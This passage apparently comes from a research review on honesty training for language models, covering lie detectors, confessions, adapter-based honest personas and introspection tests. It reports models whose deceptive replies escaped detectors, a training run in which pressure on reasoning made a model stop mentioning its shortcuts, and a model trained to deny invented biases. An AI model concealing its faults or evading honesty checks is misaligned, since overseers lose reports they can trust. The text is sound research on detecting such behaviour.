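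When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the labelling stage, 34% of the smallest model's replies after training were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The detector does not fully explain this decline with model size, because the larger models were already less deceptive before the final stage of training.

False alarms are the main practical obstacle. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on replies written by people or other models, then applied them to replies from the model they were training. At high detection rates, such a detector flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful replies. A cheaper version of the method gives every flagged reply the low score, whether or not it is truthful. This worked about as well, even with many false alarms. A likely reason is that a flagged truthful reply scores the same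 as a flagged lie, but an unflagged truthful reply scores higher, so the labels favour honesty overall.

### Separating the report from the answer

Training can also teach a model not to mention its own bad conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't used for any released model.

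During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The pressure seems to have made the model less disposed to report its shortcuts. The figures don't show whether the model still recognised the unmentioned ones as shortcuts.

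One response is to reward the report separately, as Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), their models learned to add a confession after the main answer, the reward for its honesty didn't depend on task performance, and the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. Separating the rewards removes a reason to hide a fault, but something still has to judge whether a confession is true. If that judge makes predictable mistakes, a model can learn to confess to whatever the judge would notice.

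Dietz and colleagues go further and train a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer. They then switch it on and ask the model to review its answer as a second, honest persona.

Dietz and colleagues created training examples by having the model do tasks under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that invited a fault, for example by telling the model to be kind about a user's essay. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 which instructions had produced each reply and had it write a first-person review that ended in PASS or FAIL. A reviewer who saw only the reply would have had less information, so they hoped that the persona would have to learn more than how to imitate such a reviewer.

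They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented biases and deny doing so. One bias was to mention countries' populations where they weren't relevant.

| Reviewer | Biased replies flagged | Clean replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The biased model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

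The table exaggerates the benefit of inside knowledge because the ordinary model had no training as a reviewer. Giving it the same adapter training would make the comparison fairer. The written reviews are better evidence, because they often named the invented biases, which nobody could have inferred from a single reply. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation, the model often listed its biases, such as asking for tips when it writes in German.

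The persona therefore seems to reveal something that the model had learned and would otherwise deny, but it may not be reporting why the model wrote a particular reply. It could instead infer the cause by matching an odd remark about a population to a stored description of the bias. The most accurate version of the method also leaves the adapter on while the model rereads its reply, which changes the states it is supposed to report. With the adapter off during the rereading, accuracy averaged over biased and clean replies fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

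Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relies on the model's own reasoning. When they paired replies with the wrong instructions, the accuracy of a persona trained on Gemma's own replies fell by 9.2 percentage points. The accuracy of a Gemma persona that was trained on Qwen's replies and was reviewing them fell by 4.5 points. Gemma had no reasoning of its own behind Qwen's replies, so Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. They call the estimate approximate. The two models' replies may also differ in how obvious their faults are, which could account for some of the gap.

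### Guesses that the model may not recognise

The persona generalised well to most kinds of fault left out of its training, but not to invented statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, there may be no conflict for the persona to report, unlike when a model flatters a user against its better judgement.

Training models to report what they know matters because leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). At these rates, if each model failed to answer 400 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra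 would give 236 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 16.

These figures don't measure lying, because a wrong answer may express a sincere false belief or a guess. Friedl and colleagues count a guess as honest if the model considers it the most probable answer, even if that probability is low. A user who gets such a guess without a warning will still be misled about how reliable it is. The rate also doesn't measure how many right answers a model withholds, so a model that declined every question would score 0%.

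The way developers score answers affects how often a model should guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. This scoring can change the model's disposition to guess, but only if some internal state tracks the probability that its answer is correct and the part of the model that produces answers can use that state.

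### Reading a state or having a theory about it

A model that learns to report its own states may be reading them, or it may have learned a theory that predicts them from the text. Both methods can be equally accurate in ordinary use. A researcher can tell them apart by changing the state while keeping the text the same, and checking whether the report changes to match. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this criterion grounding, which requires a description to depend causally on what it describes.

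Suppose a neuron, one of the units inside a model, has a value of 3 after French words and 0 otherwise. A model could report the value correctly just by recognising French. If a researcher sets the neuron to 7 during a French sentence, a model that reads the neuron should report 7, while one that infers the value from the language will still report 3.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, ran this kind of test on eight models. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to report internal values accurately on natural text, but mostly by inferring the values from the text instead of reading them. When the researchers replaced the values, the reports followed the new ones fairly well for some early layers, with a correlation of up to 0.86. For late layers, the reports were no better than chance unless the value was at the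 last word before the question.

Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training itself. They minimised

w × E + (1 − w) × R + b × D,

where E is the error on natural values, R is the error on replaced values, D measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original, and w and b are weights. A theory based on the text can't predict a random replacement, so the model has to read the state to reduce R. This largely repaired the reports, and the improvement carried over to other word positions, though not to neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered.

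When Tang and colleagues kept the original model unchanged while it processed the text, ordinary fine-tuning produced reports that failed the test even for early layers. They conclude that the models couldn't report some of their natural states until training had altered them. In those cases, honesty training would have to give the model access to its states as well as the disposition to report them honestly.

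Training a model to report may not always be necessary. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models trained only to make decisions came to report their preferences faithfully. In the faithful models, the preferences were represented in the same place as the mechanism that appeared to report them. The method can distinguish groups of models but not individual models, and the preferences were very simple.

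Lindsey tested whether models can introspect without special training. He recorded a model's internal state on text with a particular feature, such as being in capitals, and subtracted its state on ordinary text to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's state while asking whether it noticed an "injected thought". At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

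A model's report can depend on an internal state without describing its content. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". The model seems to have detected something unusual and then made up what it was.

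Some of the denials resembled the faulty-layer model. In trials where a model said it had noticed nothing, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection. Later layers suppressed this signal. The model may have had the content while the later layers blocked access to it.

Even a model that detects an injection may only be detecting something odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these cases as injections, although the instructions explained the difference. The paper also re-examined tests in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models, so the tests didn't require access to those states.

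Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that changing a model's emotion-related states changed its numerical ratings of them, so the ratings passed a basic causal test. But asking for a rating also altered the state, and the rating didn't track the state as it was before the question. If someone asks a model whether it was uncertain a moment ago, its answer could therefore reflect its actual state after the question rather than before it.

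*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment that injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and could still be detected where the answer formed. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state more often than in matched control conditions in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

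Researchers could use these tests to check trained personas and confessions. They could give two copies of a model different invented biases, attach the same adapter to both, and show them the same reply. If each copy named its own bias, the report would depend on what that copy had learned. To test whether the report describes the cause of a particular reply, researchers would also have to switch off the bias while the model wrote the reply, and see whether the persona stopped reporting it as the cause.

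### Matching the remedy to the failure

Honesty training can't repair every wrong answer, because many of them come from models that aren't disposed to hide anything.

| Why the answer is wrong | What is missing | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the fact | content | training data or a reference source |
| It stored the fact but doesn't recall it | access | reasoning before it answers, or a more familiar context |
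| A late layer overrides the right verdict | access | training that connects the verdict to the answer |
| The threshold between YES and NO is misplaced | a suitable threshold | a new cutoff, or worked examples |
| The model doesn't follow the format | practice with questions | training on questions and replies |
| It guesses without saying so | a disposition to admit doubt | scoring in which errors cost more than "I don't know" |
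| It conceals the fact | a disposition to disclose | honesty training, with a separate reward for the report |

Honesty fine-tuning helped censored models state facts they had withheld, but fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also helped. A training method's success therefore doesn't prove what kind of failure it corrected.

Mistaking failed recall for lying is particularly harmful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, of which 950 are failures of recall and 50 are lies. A developer who labels them all as lies and rewards confessions will teach the model to say "I lied" whenever its answer is probably wrong. If it confesses to lying in all 1,000 cases, 95% of the confessions will be false. Dietz and colleagues warn of a similar effect and try to train only on faults that the model was aware of.

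A lie detector trained on the same labels would mostly learn to recognise uncertainty. It would flag true but hesitant answers and might miss a lie about something the model knew well. In the cheaper version of Hollinsworth and colleagues' method, those true answers would then receive the same penalty as lies. The 950 failures of recall would remain, although some might have needed only a little reasoning.

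Before calling a wrong answer a lie, a developer can help the model recall the fact without removing any motive the model may have to conceal it. For example, she could let the model reason for longer while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A model that had failed to recall the fact will often correct itself, whereas a model that is concealing it has no new reason to tell the truth. If the answer stays wrong, she still can't conclude that the model lied, because reasoning often failed to bring out stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' test.
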